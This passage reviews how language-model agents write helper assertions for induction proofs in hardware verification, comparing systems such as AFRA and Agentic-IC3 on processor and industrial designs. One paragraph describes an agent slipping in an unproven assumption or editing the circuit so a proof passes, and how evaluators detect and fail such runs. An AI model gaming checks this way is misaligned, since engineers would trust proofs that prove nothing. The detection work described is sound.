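| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | holds |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | holds |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | fails |

The last row is a counterexample to induction (CTI), a state in which every assertion holds but from which a single tick leads to a violation. Unlike an ordinary counterexample, a CTI does not have to start from reset. Su, Bu and colleagues (2026) explain in *CIII* that if the assertion is true, every CTI must be unreachable, because otherwise the circuit could run from reset into that state and on to the violation. The engineer therefore has to work out why the circuit can never reach that state.

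Adding `never_both` as a helper removes the second and fourth rows, and `ack1` is 1 after the tick in the two that remain. `never_both` passes induction by itself, so the tool proves the two assertions together.

If a model had instead proposed the false helper `!ack0`, `hand_over` would pass its step immediately, because `!ack0` excludes all four rows. But the tool must also prove `!ack0`, and it would find a counterexample in which client 0 alone makes a request.

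The same protection applies to any set of assertions. If the whole set passes the base case and the induction step, no assertion can be the first to fail, because all of them held in the cycle before. The assertions can therefore be used to prove each other without circular reasoning, since each proof assumes the others only in earlier cycles.

None of this protects against `assume property (!ack0)`, which the tool would accept without proof. Systems that use agents therefore have to prevent them from adding such assumptions. Su and colleagues count a run as failed if the model adds an assumption or edits the circuit. Ding and colleagues attach the agent's file to a fresh copy of the design and compare the list of assumptions with the original before each check.

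### Finding helpers by hand

On industrial designs, finding the right helper can take much longer than the proof. *Achieving Full Liveness Proofs via a Systematic Assume-Guarantee Approach*, by Simic and Baddam, describes a state machine in a Qualcomm processor that clears outdated entries from a memory. After a week, the tool had neither proved nor disproved that the machine always finishes. Simic and Baddam replaced this liveness property with a chain of simpler ones, including a limit of 261 on how often a certain event can occur while the machine steps an index from 0 to 127.

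The tool could not prove that limit either. Its CTI started with the index at 124 and the event count at 256. Simic and Baddam knew that the event occurs at most twice per index step, so the count at that point can be no higher than 2 × (124 + 1) = 250. Their helper states this relation:

```
count <= (idx + 1) * 2
```

With this and other helpers, the tool finished the whole chain within hours. Simic and Baddam write that finding a helper often takes a lot of effort and deep knowledge of the design, and that complicated helpers can slow later proofs.

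*Generative AI Augmented Induction-based Formal Verification* (Kumar and Gadde, 2024), from Infineon, was an early attempt to have a language model write helper assertions. The model was given the RTL and the waveform of a failed induction step. In the paper's example, two 32-bit counters start at zero and always advance together. The assertion `&count1 |-> &count2` requires all bits of the second counter to be 1 whenever all bits of the first are. The induction step fails if the tool starts with, say, `count1` one below its maximum and `count2` at 5. The model proposed `count1 == count2`, which completes the proof. Kumar and Gadde also tried the method on error-correction circuits but give no success rates.

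Lengthening the k-induction window is practical for only one of these two examples. For `hand_over`, two cycles are enough without a helper assertion, because no tick leads into a state with both grants high. The counters would need a window of about 4.3 billion cycles, because two mismatched counters can run that long before the first one reaches its maximum.

### Large Lemma Miners

Peled and colleagues, who use the arbiter as their example, released the first version of *Large Lemma Miners* in November 2025. They gave each model a circuit and a true assertion that fails one-step induction, usually with a few worked examples from other circuits. They compared two ways of prompting:

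- In the single-prompt scheme, the model answers the same prompt up to five times, and the system pools all the helpers it suggests.
- In the agentic scheme, the model has up to five rounds. After each one, it learns which of its helpers hold.

A checker discards helpers that fail within 30 cycles of reset. It sorts the rest, putting those that pass induction by themselves first. It then tests whether the first helper completes the proof, then the first two together, and so on.

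The first version reported success on 87 percent of 94 tasks. In the newer version, with 109 tasks and six models, the agentic scheme solved 98 tasks and the single prompt solved 90. These totals count a task as solved if any model solved it with any number of worked examples. The best model, Claude 4.7 Opus, solved 94 with the agentic scheme and 88 with the single prompt. Some tasks appeared in the prompts as worked examples or were variants of those examples. Without these tasks, the success rate is 84 percent.

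Eleven tasks remained unsolved. The models had trouble with variants in which a register could overflow or had no initial value, because these need an additional helper. They also failed on two of the three assertions that span three or more cycles, and on one that combines six requirements. On larger arbiters, some models failed mainly because they wrote loops that SVA syntax does not allow. The same helpers worked when written out for each client.

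Peled and colleagues tested whether the models could produce hard-to-find helpers, using 31 tasks on which at least one of three tools (Jasper, VC Formal and the open-source rIC3) needed more than ten minutes. The models solved 27 of these within an hour. But the three tools rarely failed on the same task, so an engineer who ran all three side by side would have needed a model for only one, a counter circuit that the models' helpers proved in 29 seconds. The model-based method also ran out of time on an arbiter with eight clients, which each tool proved in five seconds or less.

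### Showing the model its failed induction steps

In their early experiments, Peled and colleagues found that giving the models counterexamples made the results worse, possibly because the messages became very long. Su and colleagues made CTIs the centre of their method in February 2026, but they shorten them first. They motivate it with a small pipeline that adds three numbers in two different orders:

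```
r1 <= a + b;    r2 <= c;
r3 <= a + c;    r4 <= b;
d1 <= r1 + r2;  d2 <= r3 + r4;
```

The assertion `d1 == d2` is true but fails the inductive step. The tool can start from a state where `d1` and `d2` are equal, `r1` is 1, and `r2`, `r3` and `r4` are 0. One tick later, `d1` is 1 and `d2` is 0. The helper `r1 + r2 == r3 + r4` is true because both sums equal a + b + c, and it excludes that starting state.

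A person sees this at once, but IC3 in its usual form builds its facts from single bits. It needs eight such facts just to exclude wrong values of the lowest bit in each of the four registers. Carries connect each higher bit to all the lower ones, and Su and colleagues show that the number of facts needed grows at least exponentially with the width of the registers.

Their system, built on rIC3, combines the model with three proof methods:

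1. Bounded model checking searches for a run from reset that breaks a helper. If it finds one, the model has to revise the helper.
2. IC3 tries to prove each assertion separately while taking the others as given. The result counts only if every assertion passes.
3. For assertions that remain open, k-induction with a window of three cycles produces a CTI. Facts that IC3 has already proved filter out some impossible ones.
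4. The system removes signal values that play no part in the failure. The model looks up the signals it needs and adds or changes a helper, and the system checks that the old CTI has disappeared.

Su and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2 on three small RISC-V processor cores, using a public set of 222 checks that compare a core with the instruction set's definition. Conventional tools solved 146 of the checks within five hours each. This is what happened to the other 76:

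| core | how it works | checks left over | solved with helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERV | single stage | 5 | 5 |
| PicoRV32 | several cycles per instruction | 38 | 38, one after the time limit |
| SERV | processes one bit at a time | 33 | 0 |

The proofs on PicoRV32 typically took one to four hours. The multiplication and division checks replaced the real arithmetic with simpler bitwise operations. With the real arithmetic, all eight checks timed out because the underlying SAT problems became too hard.

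On SERV, an addition takes roughly one cycle per bit, so even the shortest run that exposes a wrong helper can take nearly 100 cycles. Bounded checking therefore doesn't catch wrong helpers early, and the model builds on them. This obstacle may have been temporary. When Ding and colleagues later ran the same system with the newer GPT-6.1-sol, it proved 90.6 percent of their 16 targets on SERV, although these may not be the same properties.

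Helpers from one proof can also speed up another. Su and colleagues took the helpers for PicoRV32's `add` instruction, renamed the signals by hand and used them as a starting point for `addi`, which adds a constant. The `addi` proof took 20 minutes, compared with more than two hours from scratch.

### Models inside the engine's search

Two systems from September 2026 connect the model to the engine's own search. Hu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Word-Level Property Directed Reachability with LLM-Driven Semantic Guidance*, present LLM4PDR, which asks OpenAI's o3 for up to five suggestions before the search begins. (PDR is another name for IC3.) The engine can use a relation such as `y == x + 2` in three ways:

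- as a building block for the facts it derives during the search
- as a candidate fact for the first of IC3's sets, after checking that it holds at reset and one tick later
- as a helper assertion that it tries to prove together with the target

If a helper assertion turns out to be false, the engine deletes it and restarts with the others. With helper assertions, LLM4PDR completed 28 proofs on 33 small arithmetic circuits, compared with 13 for the standard version of Pono, the open-source model checker it is built on. No single way of using the suggestions was best on every circuit. On a signal-processing circuit that the engine proved in 614 seconds without a language model, building blocks cut the time to 3 seconds, while candidate facts raised it to 3,445 seconds.

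In *Agentic-IC3* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the model takes part throughout the search. One example checks that two copies of a controller finish at the same time. Starting from a bad state, Pono's ordinary search derived that one bit of the first controller's state is 0, which is true only for the first tick. The agent, which could read the RTL, proposed that the two controllers are always in the same state. The agent can also define a new quantity for the engine to report, such as the sum of two counters, and withdraw an earlier suggestion that has led to a dead end.

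With GPT-5.6-Sol, Agentic-IC3 solved 10 of 14 benchmarks within an hour, including four that none of the three conventional or learning-based checkers in the comparison solved. On the ten it solved, it spent 87 percent of the time waiting for the agent's answers.

### AFRA: a proof as a graph

The designs in these experiments have at most a few thousand lines of code. In November 2026, Ding and colleagues at UCLA and NVIDIA presented AFRA (Agentic Full Reset Abstraction), which they tested on industrial designs of up to 118,900 lines. "Full reset abstraction" means induction that may start from any state.

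They began by studying finished proofs. These came from a basic setup in which an agent writes helpers, Jasper reports which assertions pass and returns CTIs for the others, and the agent revises the set. Once a set was complete, they removed one helper at a time and rechecked the rest until no further assertion failed. They drew an arrow from the removed helper to each assertion that failed without it. On the arbiter, the only arrow runs from `never_both` to `hand_over`. In real proofs, the arrows form many layers, with simple facts about single modules at the bottom and the targets near the top.

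These graphs pointed to three reasons why agents get stuck:

- Depth. Helpers in the upper layers often connect several parts of the design, which makes them hard to express with existing signals. Across 389 proofs, 59 percent of the upper-layer helpers related several module instances, compared with 35 percent in the lower layers.
- Buried causes. Many helpers hold only together. In a task built around the Hazard3 processor, 57 helpers depended on one another, so one missing helper made all of them fail and produced a flood of CTIs.
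- Little sign of progress. A target stays unproven until the set is complete, and a larger set is not necessarily closer to completion. A round can take more than an hour, and most rounds prove no new target.

AFRA deals with depth by letting the agent write modelling code, extra registers that record information the design does not keep. Darbari and Singleton's 2016 queue counter served the same purpose. In the Corundum network card's unit for fetching descriptors (records of data to transfer), the agent's modelling code counts the descriptors at each stage and stores their identification numbers. The agent can then assert that the number of items that entered a stage equals the number that left plus the number still inside. AFRA rejects any modelling code that drives or restricts the circuit, and Jasper still has to prove every helper assertion. The prompt includes the instruction "model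 the question, not the machine", since a counter usually takes less computation than a copy of the design.

### Loops that a longer window cannot remove

To find buried causes, AFRA separates two kinds of CTI. Ding and colleagues illustrate them with a circuit that has three one-bit registers, x, y and z, and an input `en`. From reset, y always stays at 0. The target fails in the last state of this path:

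| step | x | y | z | en | target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | holds |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | holds |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | holds |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | | fails |

Step 2 repeats the state of step 0, so the path can cycle through the first two states any number of times. This is a spurious loop, a cycle of unreachable states that satisfy the target but can lead to a violation. With a window of K cycles, the path must have K good states in a row before the bad one, and the loop can supply them for any K.

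By contrast, a chain of unreachable states has a beginning, so a long enough window rules it out. The mismatched counters form a very long chain of this kind. If they had a pause input, they could stay in one mismatched state forever, and no window would be long enough.

A tool can require that a path never repeat a state, but checking this takes more computation as the window grows. Without that requirement, only a helper assertion can rule out a spurious loop. In the three-register circuit, `!y` does this because it is true from reset and excludes both looping states.

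AFRA searches for loops directly. Let T(s, s′) describe one legal tick under the current helpers and assumptions, and let P be the target. The query asks for a path of n ticks with a loop of length ℓ, where ℓ is less than n:

```
T(s₀,s₁) ∧ T(s₁,s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(s_{n−1},s_n)
∧ s_ℓ = s₀
∧ P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(s_{n−1}) ∧ ¬P(s_n)
```

The path may start in any state. The second line requires it to return to that state after ℓ ticks, with the same value in every register, including those in the agent's modelling code. The third requires the target to hold until the last state and fail there. In the example, ℓ is 2 and n is 3. AFRA searches only for loops of length 1 and 2, which are common in hardware and take little computation to find. The agent still receives longer loops as ordinary CTIs.

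The agent works on loops first. Its prompt tells it to explain each loop as a chain of waits (which part waits for which, and what it is holding) and then find the rule that makes the loop impossible, such as a limit on the number of items in a queue. When the search finds no more loops or runs out of time, the agent chooses a window length and deals with the remaining CTIs.

This gives the agent much less to read. On tasks that AFRA solved completely and Su and colleagues' system did not, the loops came to about 50,000 tokens per run, compared with about 603,000 for the raw counterexamples. No state repeated in 98 percent of the raw counterexamples, so the agent could not have told a loop from a chain.

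### Results from small cores to industrial designs

Ding and colleagues tested AFRA on 587 target properties from 13 design families. Each task had a budget of four hours, except P5, the most complex, which had 24. The table compares AFRA, running on GPT-6.1-sol, with the same model in Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent (not the model of that name from the 2023 experiments), and with rIC3, the best of the model checkers that ran without an agent. P1 to P5 are anonymised industrial families:

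| family | type of design | targets | AFRA | same model in Codex | rIC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERV | small processor core | 16 | 100% | 100% | 50.0% |
| CVA6 | processor core | 63 | 57.1% | 53.2% | 30.2% |
| OpenPiton | many-core processor | 54 | 37.0% | about 26% | 20.4% |
| Nyuzi | graphics processor | 48 | 100% | 60.4% | 12.5% |
| Corundum | network card | 47 | 93.6% | 52.1% | 17.0% |
| PULP | crossbar | 3 | 100% | 83.3% | 0% |
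| NVDLA | AI accelerator | 4 | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenTitan | security chip | 9 | 100% | 27.8% | 0% |
| P1 | crossbar switch | 10 | 100% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| P2 | GPU memory hub | 4 | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| P3 | GPU memory hub | 36 | 66.7% | 0% | 0% |
| P4 | GPU memory hub | 288 | 54.2% | 0% | 0% |
| P5 | CPU interconnect unit | 5 | 100% | 0% | could not read it |
| average over families | | 587 | 80.5% | 36.4% | 10.8% |

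The average gives PULP's three targets as much weight as P4's 288. AFRA still leads when every target counts equally. It proved about 64 percent of them, while the plain coding agent proved about 22 percent.

Size does not explain which circuits are hard. The open-source designs have at most 20,300 lines and the industrial ones have 9,500 to 118,900, yet AFRA did worse on the open-source CVA6 and OpenPiton than on most of the industrial families. On CVA6, it barely outperformed the plain agent. The gain was largest on designs where the plain agent proved little or nothing, such as P5, where AFRA's proof used 994 helpers.

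The percentages are averages of two runs with very different results. The runs proved 22 and 52 percent of the targets on OpenPiton, and about 36 and 72 percent on P4. An engineer who gets no proof from one run may well get one by trying again.

Other systems for finding helpers did much worse with the same model. Su and colleagues' system averaged 25.3 percent, Agentic-IC3 14.1 percent and LLM4PDR 0.3 percent. Ding and colleagues rebuilt Agentic-IC3 and LLM4PDR from their papers because no code was available, so the original systems may perform better than those two figures suggest. ChatSVA, which was not designed for this task, averaged 3.7 percent.

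To separate the effects of AFRA's two main ideas, modelling code and the search for loops, Ding and colleagues added them one at a time on the industrial designs. The basic setup proved 14.0 percent of the targets, averaged over the five families. Adding modelling code raised the figure to 36.7 percent, and adding the loop search as well raised it to 74.2 percent. P4 and P5 had no proofs until the researchers added the loop search. The agent had broken every loop the search found in 83 percent of the runs that proved all their targets, compared with 30 percent of the unfinished runs.

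Checks from reset refuted only 0.9 percent of the helpers that AFRA's agent proposed. In Peled and colleagues' experiments, which used earlier models and other circuits, about a fifth of Claude 4.7 Opus's suggestions contained errors or failed within 30 cycles. For AFRA's newer model, the main difficulty seems to be finding missing helpers rather than avoiding false ones.

### Time and cost

Checking the proof is fast once the helpers exist. On the ten industrial tasks that AFRA solved completely, Jasper took between 1.6 and 21 minutes with the helpers, with a median of 7.3. Without them, it proved none of these tasks in 12 hours, even with 100 processor cores instead of 16. Ding and colleagues report the ratio of these times, between 33 and 454, as the speedup. This excludes the time the agent spent finding the helpers, but the speedup matters to a design team that reruns its proofs after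 every code change.

AFRA averaged 88 minutes per task, including the agent's work, and 67 minutes for the tasks it solved. Su and colleagues' system took 102 minutes and proved less than a third as much. The whole comparison used more than 3,000 hours of agent time, which limited how many variants the researchers could test.

To reduce the cost of commercial models, they also trained an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. Rewarding only complete proofs would have left little to learn from, so they measured partial progress against a finished proof of the same task. They keep the model's helpers that hold when the finished proof is taken as given. Then they assume those helpers and the targets, and count which helpers of the finished proof still fail. If H is the model's set of helpers, the work left to do is

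```
D(H) = Σ g(nᵢ)·(1 + dᵢ/d_max) + (1 if a target is unproven)
Φ(H) = ln(1 + D(H)) / ln(1 + D(∅))
```

The sum runs over groups of helpers that depend on one another. Here nᵢ is the number of helpers still missing from group i, dᵢ is the group's layer in the graph, and d_max is the highest layer. The weight g(n) doubles with each missing helper up to six and then grows by one for each additional one, so a single large group cannot dominate the sum. Φ starts at 1 with no helpers and reaches 0 when the proof is complete.

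After the agent's first edit, Φ ranked the successful run above the unsuccessful one in 76 percent of pairs. The depth of the bounded proof, a more obvious measure of progress, did so in 62 percent.

The model first learned from runs by Kimi K3, a larger open model, that had made good progress by this measure, and then from a mixture of those and its own. These are the average results over the 13 families:

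| model | setup | targets proven |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | plain coding agent | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | AFRA | 22.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained | AFRA | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after further training | AFRA | 36.3% |
| Kimi K3 | plain coding agent | 25.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | plain coding agent | 21.1% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | plain coding agent | 36.4% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | AFRA | 80.5% |

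AFRA's tools and the training each contributed about ten points before the further training. The trained model beats Opus 5.5 and its own teacher, Kimi K3, but those two worked without AFRA's tools, so the table doesn't show that the trained model is better at finding helpers. In the main evaluation, it proved nothing on P2 to P5. It also took longer, at 164 minutes per task, but it ran on the researchers' own hardware and so incurred no commercial model fees.

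### Who chose the targets

AFRA starts with properties that someone else has chosen. Verification experts wrote the industrial ones for sign-off, the final approval of a design, and reviewed the open-source ones to the same standard. Ding and colleagues say they did not look for bugs and do not claim to automate sign-off, which would also require a complete set of assertions.

The difference matters to an engineer using both kinds of system. If a model writes the empty, same-cycle version of the AXI rule, the tool proves it without any helpers. If an expert writes the correct version and the proof stalls in a large interconnect, AFRA may finish it. No helper can complete the proof of a false target, but an agent may spend its four hours looking for one before anyone suspects a bug in the circuit.
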